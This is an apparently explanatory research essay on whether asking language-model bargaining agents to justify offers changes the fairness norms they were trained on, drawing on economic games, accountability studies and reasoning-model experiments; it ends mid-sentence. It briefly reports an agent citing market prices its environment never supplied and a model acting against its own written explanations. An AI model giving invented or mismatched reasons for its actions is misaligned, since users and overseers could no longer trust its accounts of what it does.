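# Whether having to justify its choices changes what an AI agent learned to do

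## What is being asked, and the games used to test it

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies increasingly use these programs as agents that negotiate prices, buy things and divide resources on someone's behalf. In training, an agent learns a tendency to keep or concede a certain amount, and having to justify its choices might change that tendency.

Suppose a developer trains a model to split $100 with a stranger, rewarding it until it offers $30 and keeps $70 nearly every time. A user then adds one line to the instructions, asking the model to explain its offer. The model might write about bargaining power and still offer $30, or it might write about equal treatment and offer $50. The model and the amount of money are the same with or without the added line, so a change from $30 to $50 would have to come from giving the reasons or from the wording that asked for them.

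### Prompt effects and training effects

A policy is the mapping from what an agent is shown to the probabilities of its actions. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, write it as

$$\pi: \mathcal{E} \longrightarrow \Delta(\mathcal{A}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of possible prompts, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions and $\Delta(\mathcal{A})$ the set of probability distributions over those actions. For the model above, $\pi$ might put a probability of 0.95 on "offer 30" when the prompt asks for a number alone. The extra line makes a different prompt, and $\pi$ may assign different probabilities to it. That difference is a prompt effect: behaviour changes while the model's weights (the numbers inside it that training adjusts) stay fixed.

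Strictly speaking, a prompt effect never changes what the agent learned. The agent had the whole mapping by the end of training, including how it responds to requests for reasons, but the developer had looked at only part of it.

Unlike a prompt effect, a training effect changes the mapping. The developer includes explanations in the training examples or rewards good explanations, which changes the model's weights. The agent may then make different offers even to people who never ask why. Deleting the line that asks for reasons removes a prompt effect but not a training effect. Measuring a prompt effect takes one model and two prompts, while measuring a training effect takes two training runs that differ only in the reasons.

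### Justifications and reasoning traces

A justification is the reasons an agent must give someone else for a choice. A reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought, is text a model writes for itself before answering, whether or not anyone asked for reasons. Much of the available evidence is about traces, so it applies only indirectly to justifications.

A trace gives the model room for intermediate steps, such as working out what each player earns under each option. A justification can do that too, but it also has a reader who may approve or disapprove. A model whose training rewarded text that readers approve of might shift towards the offer that is easiest to defend. If offers change when a model writes a trace, the extra computation could therefore explain the whole change, but a lack of change wouldn't rule out an effect from having to justify the offer to a reader.

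The order of the reasons and the choice also matters. In the reasons-first condition the agent writes its reasons before choosing, and in the choice-first condition it writes them afterward. Models produce text in sequence, so reasons written after an offer cannot change it. But the requirement to give reasons can still affect the offer, because it is in the prompt from the start.

The comparison for both is a direct answer, where the agent states only its choice. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that tell the model to divide 100 dollars and output only an integer. This condition is less clean with newer models, which may write out reasoning before they answer. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, also asked for only a number, but DeepSeek-R1, a model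 built to reason before it answers, still wrote a long trace. One trace, for a split of 20 rupees, started from the theoretical minimum of 1 rupee, mentioned that people in experiments reject low offers, and then turned to amounts between 4 and 8.

Agents are sometimes required to write explanations that no other player sees. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, agents wrote these explanations separately from the messages they sent their partners. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing deal in 13 cases, and in 11 of them it recommended rejection in its explanation. Requiring an agent to give reasons evidently doesn't guarantee that it will act on them.

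### The four games

Most of the experiments use a few games from experimental economics. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) includes versions of four of them with stakes of 100 points.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers the other player some of the 100 points. If the responder accepts, the split stands, and if the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about points should accept anything above zero, so a proposer who also cares only about points should offer 1. In the dictator game, the other player can't refuse, so a self-interested player should give 0. People offer more than this in both games. In the human experiments that Polachek and colleagues review, proposers offer around 40% on average, responders often reject offers below 20%, and people give less when the other player can't refuse.

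That last gap helps interpret what a trained agent has learned. An agent that offers 30% in the ultimatum game may have learned to always give 30%, or to give just enough to avoid a rejection, and ultimatum offers alone can't separate the two. In the dictator game, an agent with a fixed 30% rule still gives 30%, while an agent that was only guarding against rejection gives nothing. An agent that cites fairness as its reason may also be trying to avoid rejection. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) read the reasons that six models gave for their ultimatum offers and found that the models most often invoked fairness as a way of getting the offer accepted.

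The prisoner's dilemma has two players choosing at the same moment. In Li and Shirado's version each starts with 100 points and either gives them all to the partner, who receives double, or keeps them. Your final points are:

| | Partner gives | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You give | 200 | 0 |
| You keep | 300 | 100 |

Keeping earns 100 points more whatever the partner does, so two self-interested players both keep and end with 100 each, half of what they would have if neither kept. The public goods game extends this problem to a group, here four players. Each player either keeps 100 points or contributes them to a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally among all four. Contributing 100 points returns only 50 to the contributor, so a self-interested player contributes nothing. If all four contribute, each finishes with 200. If three contribute and one free-rides, the free-rider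 finishes with 250 and the contributors with 150 each.

People's behavior falls well between full cooperation and none. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites meta-analyses in which about 37% of people cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and players contribute an average of 37.7% of what they hold to public goods. Even in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, when nobody can retaliate, 10 to 20% typically still cooperate.

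### How training instils a norm, and how researchers test it elsewhere

Developers can train a model to offer 30 in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it example transcripts and adjust its weights to make the text of those examples more probable. If the proposers in the transcripts offer 30, the model learns to do the same, and if they also give reasons, it learns to produce similar ones. In reinforcement learning, the model plays the game itself, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The reward may depend only on the money, or also on any reasons the model writes. The trained norm is the rule of division or cooperation that the model learns by either method.

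The two methods can change the same agent in different ways. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small models trained on negotiation tasks with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning taught the models bargaining moves and phrases. Reinforcement learning then changed when the agent committed itself, and the share of messages with phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" rose to 13.3%. On a task modelled on Craigslist sales, the agent also cited market prices that its environment had not supplied. This is a small warning that an agent can learn to give reasons as bargaining moves, whether or not they are true.

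A test is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training situations in some stated way, such as new stakes, a new game or a new kind of partner. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a buyer and tested it on 128 negotiations held back from training. These were new cases of the same type, so they tested ordinary generalisation. The out-of-distribution tests put the same buyer against sellers stronger than any it had trained against, and against sellers instructed to be adversarial.

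Test conditions that differ from training are not always harder. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) tested a trained seller on a more varied pool of buyers and also switched off a rule on opening offers, so buyers could signal their budgets more clearly. Some untrained models got better at finding the best buyer as a result. The trained seller still earned the highest total reward, though it closed relatively few deals. To interpret a claim that a norm "generalised", readers therefore need to know what changed between training and test. Both of these studies scored the agent's own gain, so neither shows how a norm of fair division carries over to new conditions.

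### Why a language model never starts from nothing

Some learning agents do begin without views on fairness. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) covers simulations of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value and updates it from reward. In these simulations, agents learned to play the ultimatum game fairly from reward alone, most clearly when they gave weight to both past experience and future payoffs.

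A language model has a prior norm, meaning the tendency it had before the experimenter's training, often towards equal splits. Part of this norm comes from the text it learned from. The ultimatum game is famous, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) suggests that training data cover the findings about it well. This familiarity can be shallow. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) reported that GPT-4 followed textbook play in the standard two-turn game but departed from it once the researchers added a third turn.

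Another part comes from post-training, the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Li and Shirado suggest that human feedback at this stage favours cooperative answers. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, one raw and one post-trained, on predicting about 10,000 human decisions in multi-round games. The raw models predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, while the post-trained models did better on one-shot textbook games. The researchers think post-training pulls a model towards behaviour people endorse and away from how people actually behave. The raw models kept their advantage when both models in a pair received identical prompts, so the difference is in the weights. But the task was to predict people, so the result only hints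 at how the models themselves would play.

Two papers report more direct signs. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that models apply stricter fairness thresholds than people and lean more towards envy-free allocations, in which nobody would rather have someone else's share. In a small test in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), Claude Opus 4.8 was told to be greedy but still proposed a 50-50 split to fair-minded and greedy responders. It kept about 90% for itself when the responder was selfless.

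Models differ widely in how generous they are at the start. Affonso measured cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma across 25 models and found rates from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). Rates also differed greatly between generations from the same company. An experimenter therefore has to measure the prior norm of the particular model.

This makes the opening example harder to interpret. If the model's prior norm was 50 and it goes back to 50 when the user asks for an explanation, reasoning about fairness may be the cause. But if no training prompt asked for reasons, the request is itself out-of-distribution, and the model may simply follow the trained norm less closely on any unfamiliar prompt.

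### What direct evidence exists

No published experiment appears to have trained a bargaining agent on a fairness norm and then randomised whether it had to give reasons across familiar and unfamiliar games. In the closest study, Dong and colleagues wrote 40 versions of each of seven economic games, changing the wording but not the payoffs, and ran four models on them with and without instructions to reason step by step. They fitted a simple description of each model's behaviour on some wordings and measured how badly it transferred to another, on a scale where 0 means the wording made no difference and 1 is the maximum. Reasoning lowered the average from 0.373 to 0.326. But it raised dependence on wording by 21% in the ultimatum game, where fairness is most obviously at issue, and by about 2% in the dictator game, while lowering it by 13.5% in the public goods game. The models produced reasoning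 traces, not justifications, most of them were small, and none had been trained on a norm for the experiment.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to requiring a justification. Its agents, again off-the-shelf models, had to state before each offer what they were conceding and what they wanted in return. Individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

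Comparing these studies can't isolate the effect of asking for a rationale. Araujo and Uhlig always asked "and why?", with the rationale placed before the offer, while Polachek and colleagues always allowed only a number. But the two teams also used different models, and the number-only instructions spelled out the argument for offering as little as possible, which could lower offers by itself.

*NormGym* (2026) studies how the choice of training objective affects generalisation to unfamiliar social norms, and reports that learning to predict which actions are permissible helps somewhat. However, predicting what a norm permits is different from justifying one's own choice under it.

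The missing study would need to train agents on at least two norms, one below the agents' prior norm and one above it. For example, one agent could be trained to offer 30 and another to offer 70. If a demand for reasons moved both towards 50, they would probably be returning to the prior norm. If it made both more generous, the reasons themselves would be the more likely cause.

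## How a demand for reasons could change a choice, and how to measure it

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability based on all the text so far, and the software running it picks one token and adds it to the text. So while the model's weights stay fixed, a request for reasons can affect an offer only through the text before it.

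### The three conditions as probabilities

Let $x$ be the description of the game, $j$ the request for reasons, $r$ the reasons the model writes and $a$ its action, such as "offer 30". With a direct answer, the probability of an action is

$$p(a \mid x).$$

In the choice-first condition it is

$$p(a \mid x, j).$$

There is no $r$ in this expression, because the reasons don't exist yet when the model writes its offer. In the reasons-first condition the probability is

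$$\sum_r p(r \mid x, j)\, p(a \mid x, j, r).$$

Here the model writes one of many possible explanations, then makes an offer that depends on it. The sum weights each explanation by how likely the model is to write it. There are too many explanations to list, so researchers estimate the sum by running the model on the same prompt many times and counting how often it makes each offer.

The sum need not equal $p(a \mid x, j)$, so the order in which the model writes its offer and its reasons can make a difference. By the law of total probability, the two would be equal if the model drew its offers and reasons from one joint distribution, whichever it wrote first, but nothing about how a model works guarantees that. For example, a model might nearly always offer 30 when it answers at once, but nearly always write a paragraph about equal treatment and then offer 50 when the reasons come first.

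The choice-first expression keeps the model's written reasons from influencing its choice only when there is a single decision. In a repeated game, the model reads its earlier reasons before it chooses again, so its second choice has the probability $p(a_2 \mid x, j, a_1, r_1, b_1)$, where $b_1$ is the partner's response in the first round. The earlier reasons, $r_1$, can affect the second choice directly, and also through $b_1$ if the partner read them. An experimenter can avoid both effects by using one round. Deleting the reasons before the next round prevents only the direct effect.

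A model that writes a reasoning trace before every answer can reason before choosing, even in the direct-answer and choice-first conditions. In the choice-first condition, the prompt already asks for a justification, so the model can draft it in the trace before choosing. The comparison works best with the trace switched off.

### The instruction part and the text part

Let $m_D$, $m_C$ and $m_R$ be the mean offers with a direct answer, choice-first and reasons-first. The total effect of asking for reasons before the choice then splits in two:

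$$m_R - m_D = \underbrace{(m_C - m_D)}_{\text{instruction part}} + \underbrace{(m_R - m_C)}_{\text{text part}}.$$

The instruction part is the effect of the request on its own. The request makes the prompt longer, suggests that someone will judge the offer, and may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Small changes in its wording could matter. Writing about people, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) point out in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* that one or two words can turn a polite request into a demand, or friendly curiosity into something closer to cross-examination.

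The effect of asking for reasons also depends on what the person has to explain. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which people made simulated investment decisions for someone else. Participants made fewer self-serving choices when they expected to explain how they had decided, but more when they expected to explain the outcome they were aiming for. If models respond similarly, "explain how you reached your offer" and "explain what your offer will achieve" could have opposite effects, so an experiment should try several requests.

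The request needs to be worded the same way in the choice-first and reasons-first conditions. If one asked for an explanation "before you choose" and the other "after you choose", the text part would include the effect of that difference in wording. One solution is to ask for an offer and an explanation without mentioning the order, and then start the model's answer for it with either "Offer:" or "Reasons:".

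The text part includes the effects of both the content of the reasons and the extra text the model has written. Experimenters can try to separate these effects by using meaningless filler. The text part can be zero even when the reasons influence the offers. For example, if half of the explanations support an offer of 20 and half support 40, each may determine the offer that follows it while the mean stays at 30.

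### The full design

The split describes one model in one game. An experiment on how reasons affect generalisation has to vary three things: whether training included reasons, which of the three conditions the test uses, and whether the test game is familiar. This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations for each trained norm.

The model trained with reasons and the model trained without them should start from the same weights and train on the same games with the same offers. The difference between their direct answers then measures the effect of training with reasons. A request for reasons is familiar only to the model trained with them. If such a request moves only the other model away from its trained norm, the unfamiliar prompt may be the cause, although the model trained with reasons may also have learned to write arguments for that norm.

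Generalisation needs a measure of how closely the agent still follows its training. Let $n$ be the trained norm and let $d$ be the average distance of the offers from it, ignoring sign. The effect of asking for reasons on generalisation is then a difference of differences:

$$G = (d_{R,U} - d_{D,U}) - (d_{R,F} - d_{D,F}),$$

where $U$ stands for unfamiliar games, $F$ for familiar ones, $R$ for reasons-first and $D$ for direct answers. The first bracket is how much further the offers move from the trained norm in unfamiliar games when the agent has to give reasons. The second is the same quantity in familiar games. Subtracting it removes any loosening that reasons cause everywhere. If $G$ is positive, the trained norm carries over worse when the agent gives reasons, and if it is negative, the norm carries over better.

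The same formula measures the training effect if $R$ stands for the model trained with reasons, $D$ for the model trained without them, and both are tested with direct answers.

All of this assumes that the trained norm implies a definite choice in the unfamiliar game. A rule of offering 30% still applies when the stakes change or when the other player can no longer refuse, but it has no obvious meaning in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player either gives everything or keeps everything.

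### An invented example

The numbers below are invented. A developer has trained a model to offer 30% of the money, without reasons in the training data, and then measures its mean offers:

| | Direct answer | Choice-first | Reasons-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar games | 30 | 30 | 32 |
| Unfamiliar games | 36 | 38 | 47 |

In the unfamiliar games, reasons raise the mean offer by 11 points, from 36 to 47. The instruction accounts for 2 of those points (36 to 38) and the text for the other 9 (38 to 47). In the familiar games, the total effect is 2 points, all from the text.

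To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that no offer is below 30, so the distance from the trained norm is the mean offer minus 30. Then

$$G = (17 - 6) - (2 - 0) = 9.$$

Giving reasons moves the agent 9 points further from its trained norm in unfamiliar games than in familiar ones. The text accounts for 7 points of this difference, $G$, because it moves the agent 9 points in unfamiliar games and 2 in familiar ones. The instruction accounts for the other 2. The text's effect in unfamiliar games equals $G$ only by coincidence.

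So the trained norm generalised worse, even though the offers moved from 14 points away from an equal split to 3. A researcher who scored fairness as closeness to 50 would report that giving reasons helped. That score may suit someone who wants a fair agent, but it doesn't measure whether the agent still does what it learned to do.

The means also don't show how the offers are distributed. A mean of 36 could come from a model that always offers 36, or from one that offers 30 in 70% of cases and 50 in the rest. If the model only makes those two offers, a mean of 47 implies that it now splits equally 85% of the time, up from 30%. It would be switching from one rule to another, not becoming slightly more generous each time. Researchers should therefore publish the whole distribution of offers.

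Chance is easier to deal with. If the distances within each cell have a standard deviation of 15 points and the experimenter collects 100 offers per cell, the standard error of $G$ is $2 \times 15/\sqrt{100} = 3$ points, so a value of 9 would be hard to attribute to chance. But this standard error only covers randomness in one trained model's answers. Another training run might produce a model that reacts differently to the request, and the experimenter can only find out by training several.

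### Why the trained norm should be unusual

Suppose the developer had trained the model to offer 50, and giving reasons raised its offers in unfamiliar situations from 44 to 49. Giving reasons may have helped the model apply what it had learned, or the model may have gone back to the equal splits it favoured before training. Both explanations predict the same offers.

The pair of agents proposed earlier, one trained to offer 30 and the other 70, can tell these explanations apart, and also a third, that reasons make a model more generous whatever it learned. If the second agent's direct offers in unfamiliar games average 64, say, the three explanations predict the following changes:

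| What reasons do | Trained to offer 30, now offers 36 | Trained to offer 70, now offers 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the trained norm | Falls towards 30 | Rises towards 70 |
| Bring back the prior norm | Rises towards 50 | Falls towards 50 |
| Make the model more generous | Rises | Rises |

No two rows are the same, but in each column two explanations predict the same result. The table assumes that the prior norm is 50. Researchers should test the original model in all three conditions before any of this training, since it may already offer 40 when it answers directly and 50 when it gives reasons.

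### Extra computation and pressure for consistency

Even a perfectly run version of this experiment would not show why the reasons mattered. At least four mechanisms are possible, and they would produce different results if the experimenter changed the game, the reasons or the reader.

The simplest way a demand for reasons could change a choice is by adding computation. An agent that has learned to offer 30% may need to work out 30% of 1,740 rupees, and a model can do this more reliably if it writes out the steps. The effect would be in the text part, would grow with the difficulty of the problem, and wouldn't depend on who reads the reasons. It could bring unfamiliar offers closer to the trained norm, because some of the original departures were mistakes. It poorly explains the jump to 47 in the invented example, at least if the stakes are 100 points, which leaves nothing to work out.

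Pressure for consistency depends on the content of the reasons. Text seldom contradicts itself, so once a model has written that both players deserve equal treatment, it becomes more likely to write "offer 50" and less likely to write "offer 30". If this is the mechanism, the offer should match whatever reason comes before it, even one the experimenter wrote. A general rule that the model stated in one game should also influence the next game, as long as the rule is still in the conversation. The pressure has limits, since in the bargaining study described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept losing deals that its own explanations recommended rejecting.

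People's choices may match their stated reasons more closely when others can see those reasons. *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* compared competition between groups with competition between individuals, and asked people why they had chosen as they did. Being accountable for their choices didn't make the choices fit their stated reasons any better. But the reasons stayed private, and the researchers thought public ones might fit better, since people whose actions contradict their stated reasons look like hypocrites.

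Experiments in which people program a bargaining agent suggest that one kind of consistency requires neither an audience nor reasons. In *Increasing Fairness by Delegating Decisions to Autonomous Agents*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch recruited 145 people online to respond to offers of 2 or 3 lottery tickets out of 20. One group answered each offer as it arrived. A second group filled in a form beforehand, stating whether a computer agent should accept each possible offer, and a third gave the same kind of instructions to a human representative. People accepted 53% of the unfair offers when they answered directly, 37% through the agent and 38% through the human.

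The participants were anonymous and didn't have to explain anything. The researchers argue that programming makes people think through every situation that could arise and find rules that hold across all of them, so they rely on norms such as fairness. The result held in both the ultimatum game and the impunity game. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses gets nothing but the proposer still keeps their share, so a wish to punish the proposer financially can't explain refusals.

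The same team reported four experiments in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents* (2018). Proposers made fairer offers through an agent than directly. In another experiment, responders who decided in advance without an agent also accepted fewer unfair offers, so deciding in advance seems to matter more than using an agent.

I think the evidence for the researchers' explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect.

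Someone filling in the form sees an offer of 2 tickets listed near an offer of 10, and that comparison could raise their standards even if they don't care about having a consistent rule. Earlier results are also mixed. De Melo and colleagues cite a negotiation study in which people programmed their agents to be more demanding than they were themselves, and a prisoner's dilemma study in which deciding in advance made no difference.

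The experiments suggest a control for language models. An experimenter can ask the model to state its offer for every level of stakes before it plays, without asking for its reasons. If this changes its offers as much as asking for reasons does, then having to justify them wasn't necessary for the change.

### Rationalisation and the audience

Reasons may also have no effect on the choice. In motivated reasoning, a model justifies the offer it already leans towards, so it writes about bargaining power when it leans towards 30 and about equal treatment when it leans towards 50. The reasons would match the offers closely, as they would under pressure for consistency. But swapping in a different reason would change the offer little, and the text part would be close to zero.

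Fourth, the model may adjust its offer to whoever will read the reasons. If so, the effect should change with the reader, even if the game and the rest of the request stay the same. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades as accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, review this research and ask when accountability reduces people's biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. They also ask whether it changes how people think or only what they say they think.

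The closest human counterpart to comparing reasons-first with choice-first is an experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and affirmative action. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before rating each policy, and others gave their ratings first. Some expected to stay anonymous. The rest expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7 where higher is more liberal, were:

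| | Anonymous | Unknown views | Liberal listener | Conservative listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughts first | 4.80 | 4.68 | 5.49 | 4.37 |
| Ratings first | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.71 | 4.67 |

When people wrote their thoughts before giving their ratings, those expecting a liberal listener gave ratings 1.12 points more liberal than those expecting a conservative one. When they gave their ratings first, the gap was 0.04. The researchers had thought people might move towards their listener's views automatically, in which case the order wouldn't have mattered.

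This complicates the split between instruction and text. For the liberal listener, the instruction part is only 0.07 (4.64 to 4.71) and the text part is 0.78 (4.71 to 5.49). Anonymous participants who wrote their thoughts first were only 0.16 more liberal than those who gave ratings first, so most of the text part depended on who was going to listen rather than on writing alone. The 9-point text part in the invented example could also be an audience effect. Checking this requires another condition, in which the model is told that nobody will read its reasons and writes them before choosing.

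The parallel isn't exact, because the researchers told participants that their written thoughts would remain confidential, which makes them more like a reasoning trace written before a justification than a justification. Also, a more generous offer costs the proposer money, unlike a rating.

The same experiment produced evidence of rationalisation. The researchers scored people's thoughts from 1 to 7 on how far they recognised and connected different sides of an issue. Among participants who gave their ratings before writing their thoughts, those who expected to justify the ratings averaged between 1.32 and 1.47, while anonymous participants averaged 1.64. Having to justify a position they had already committed to made people's thinking more one-sided. The highest average, 2.05, came from people who wrote their thoughts first and didn't know their listener's views.

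Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. He said the kind that does comes before the decision and involves an audience that people respect but whose views they don't know. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, note that accountability has made people's probability estimates better calibrated but has also made them stick longer with failing investments.

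Patil and colleagues warn that people who know what their evaluators approve of may simply conform to it, and that most laboratory experiments have left the evaluators' standards vague. A language model may rarely face an audience with unknown views, because post-training gives it a great deal of evidence about which answers people like. A bare request to "explain your offer" could therefore have the same effect as a request from an audience known to favour equal splits.

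Tetlock also told Beck about what he calls elastic-band shifts, in which people move towards an audience's views and snap back when it leaves. A model with fixed weights always returns to its old behaviour in a new conversation, because it keeps nothing from the previous one. A more informative test is to withdraw the request within the same conversation, by telling the model that nobody will read any further reasons but leaving its earlier ones in place. Its offers should return to their old level if it was responding to its reader, and stay where they are if it was trying to be consistent with what it had written.

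### Negotiators who answer to someone else

Findings on whether accountability makes people fairer are mixed. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes experiments in which students dividing hypothetical rewards favoured their own group less if they knew they would have to justify their decisions. *How Do Incentives Lead to Deception in Advisor–Client Interactions?* cites work by De Cremer and Van Dijk on social dilemmas like the public goods game. In that work, people given more money than others contributed more when they were accountable for it.

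Negotiators, by contrast, tend to become more competitive. Gelfand and Realo (1999), in *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations*, review two decades of experiments in which people bargained on behalf of a group. Those who had to answer to the group conceded less, made more threats and found it harder to reach agreement. In a 1973 experiment by Benton and Druckman, representatives without instructions from their group bargained much like those whose group had told them to compete. They apparently assumed the group wanted them to be tough. O'Connor (1997), in *Groups and solos in context*, found that accountability made people negotiating alone more competitive, but in teams the pressure was spread across the members and each felt little responsibility for the result.

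The obvious difference is the audience. Someone contributing to a common pot has to justify the choice to people who benefit from the contribution, while a representative has to justify it to people who benefit from a hard bargain.

Gelfand and Realo argue that people's own norms matter as well. They had 51 pairs of American students negotiate the terms of an advertisement, each student on behalf of a "manager". In the accountable condition, the students knew they would have to write a one-page essay justifying the deal. The manager would then evaluate them and decide how many of their earned lottery tickets they could keep. In the other condition, the deal was confidential and the student and manager shared the tickets equally.

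The students also filled in a questionnaire on collectivism, the degree to which people see themselves as part of a group. Among accountable pairs, more collectivist pairs were more willing to concede, reported more cooperative behaviour and earned more points. Among unaccountable pairs, the relationship was reversed. Gelfand and Realo conclude that accountability brings out whatever behaviour a person has learned to regard as normal. For their American students, that could be competition or cooperation.

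If something similar holds for language models, a demand for reasons would bring out the prior norm, and the same demand could make one model more generous and another less so. The evidence is indirect, even for people. The experiment had a small sample, and the accountable students faced an evaluation and a possible loss of tickets as well as an essay, so it can't show the effect of the essay alone.

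A simple experiment on models can separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of an audience. The same agent, trained to offer 30, can write its reasons for nobody, for the person receiving the offer, or for the client whose money it is spending, with no score or reward attached. If only the extra computation matters, the offers should be the same in all three cases. If the agent is responding to its audience, it should offer more when the recipient will read its reasons and less when the client will. The client is probably the more common reader in practice, since companies want these agents to bargain on someone's behalf and that person is usually the one who asks for an explanation.

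## Experiments that prompt models to reason in bargaining and cooperation games

Li and Shirado (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always contributes in a one-shot public goods game when it answers directly, but usually keeps its points when it has to write out several steps of reasoning first. The drop is far too large to be chance. It is less clear whether reasoning makes models less cooperative in general, and later experiments have had mixed results.

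### GPT-4o in a one-shot public goods game

The game was the four-player version described earlier, in which a contribution of 100 points returns only 50 to the player who makes it. The prompt gave the rules and added that everything else, including which strategies are preferable, was uncertain. It did not tell the model to maximize its points. Li and Shirado ran each condition 100 times. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96% of trials.

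To make the model reason, they required it to answer in two labelled fields, a list of reasoning steps and then a conclusion. They set the number of steps in advance and repeated the request whenever the list had a different number. Cooperation fell by about 60% with five or six steps and didn't recover with longer lists, standing at 33% with 15 steps.

In one five-step trial, GPT-4o clarified the objective, worked out the results of contributing and of keeping its points, compared the two, and then considered uncertainty and made sure of its self-interest. The arithmetic behind this kind of reasoning is correct, because keeping the points earns the player 50 more whatever the others do. But the prompt didn't make the player's own points the goal. If GPT-4o had reasoned about how to maximise the group's total, it would have recommended contributing, and its arithmetic would have been just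 as correct, since every contribution turns 100 points into 200.

So extra computation probably doesn't explain the drop by itself. The model also had to choose an objective, and once it had written down a selfish one, the rest of its reasoning followed from that. An experimenter could test this by writing the first step for the model, using "maximise the group's total" in half the trials and "maximise your own points" in the other half, then letting the model write the remaining steps.

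The second technique was reflection, in which GPT-4o answered directly and was then told to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and respond again. This reduced cooperation by 57.7%, to roughly 40% of trials. If pressure to be consistent were the main influence on the model's choices, it should have kept to the contribution it had just announced.

However, asking the model to answer again may itself suggest that its previous answer was wrong. The model's previous answer was almost always to contribute, so nearly any switching would lower cooperation. The experiment had no condition in which the model answered twice without reflecting.

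The test with reasoning steps also lacked a choice-first condition. It therefore measures the total effect of asking for reasoning before the choice, but can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the reasoning text. Its answers used a two-field format, while the direct answers were in ordinary prose. Reflection used ordinary prose too and produced a similar fall, so the format is unlikely to fully explain the result.

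### Models built to reason

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before they answer. They took one pair from each of four companies and ran each model 100 times on six games. These were the results for the three games about cooperation, with the ordinary model first:

| | Dictator game, average points given | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | Public goods game, contributed |
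|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o1 | 49.6, then 42.0 | 95%, then 16% | 96%, then 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, then Flash Thinking | 47.3, then 29.7 | 96%, then 3% | 100%, then 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then R1 | 48.8, then 27.6 | 3%, then 0% | 23%, then 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then with extended thinking | 41.0, then 32.1 | 100%, then 96% | 99%, then 93% |

The reasoning model cooperated less in all twelve comparisons. But ordinary models don't always cooperate either. DeepSeek-V3 almost never did in the prisoner's dilemma, even without a reasoning trace.

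The other three games were about punishment. In the ultimatum game, the model was the responder and named the lowest offer it would accept. In another game, it could give up 6 points to take 30 from a partner who had failed to share, and in the last, it could do the same to someone who had taken points from a third player. A purely self-interested player would never give up points to punish someone. In this last game, OpenAI's o1 punished the taker in 59% of trials, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. The drop between the two Gemini models was smaller.

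DeepSeek-R1 doesn't fit that pattern. Although it gave less in the dictator game, its lowest acceptable offer in the ultimatum game was 21.9 points, more than double DeepSeek-V3's 10, and it punished the taker in every trial. This isn't the textbook self-interest that o1 came closer to, though it could be a kind of toughness.

Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds of a public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In groups with two of each, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. Over the rounds, GPT-4o contributed less often and o1 more often, so the gap narrowed. Cooperation in these mixed groups started at 57.5% and ended below 50%. A cooperative model can therefore cooperate less because of how its partners reason, even if its instructions stay the same.

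Li and Shirado speculate that the models' selfishness may reflect a competitive outlook inherited from early reasoning techniques, some of which researchers developed to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. They didn't test this idea. Newer models have since superseded all the ones in this study, so its results are for an earlier generation.

### Why comparing two models isn't enough

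The gap between GPT-4o and o1 looks like an effect of reasoning, but the two models have different weights. OpenAI may have changed the training data, the preference training and much else between them. Let $c$ be a cooperation rate, let $A$ be the ordinary model and $B$ the reasoning model, and let $D$ and $R$ stand for direct answers and answers after a trace. Then

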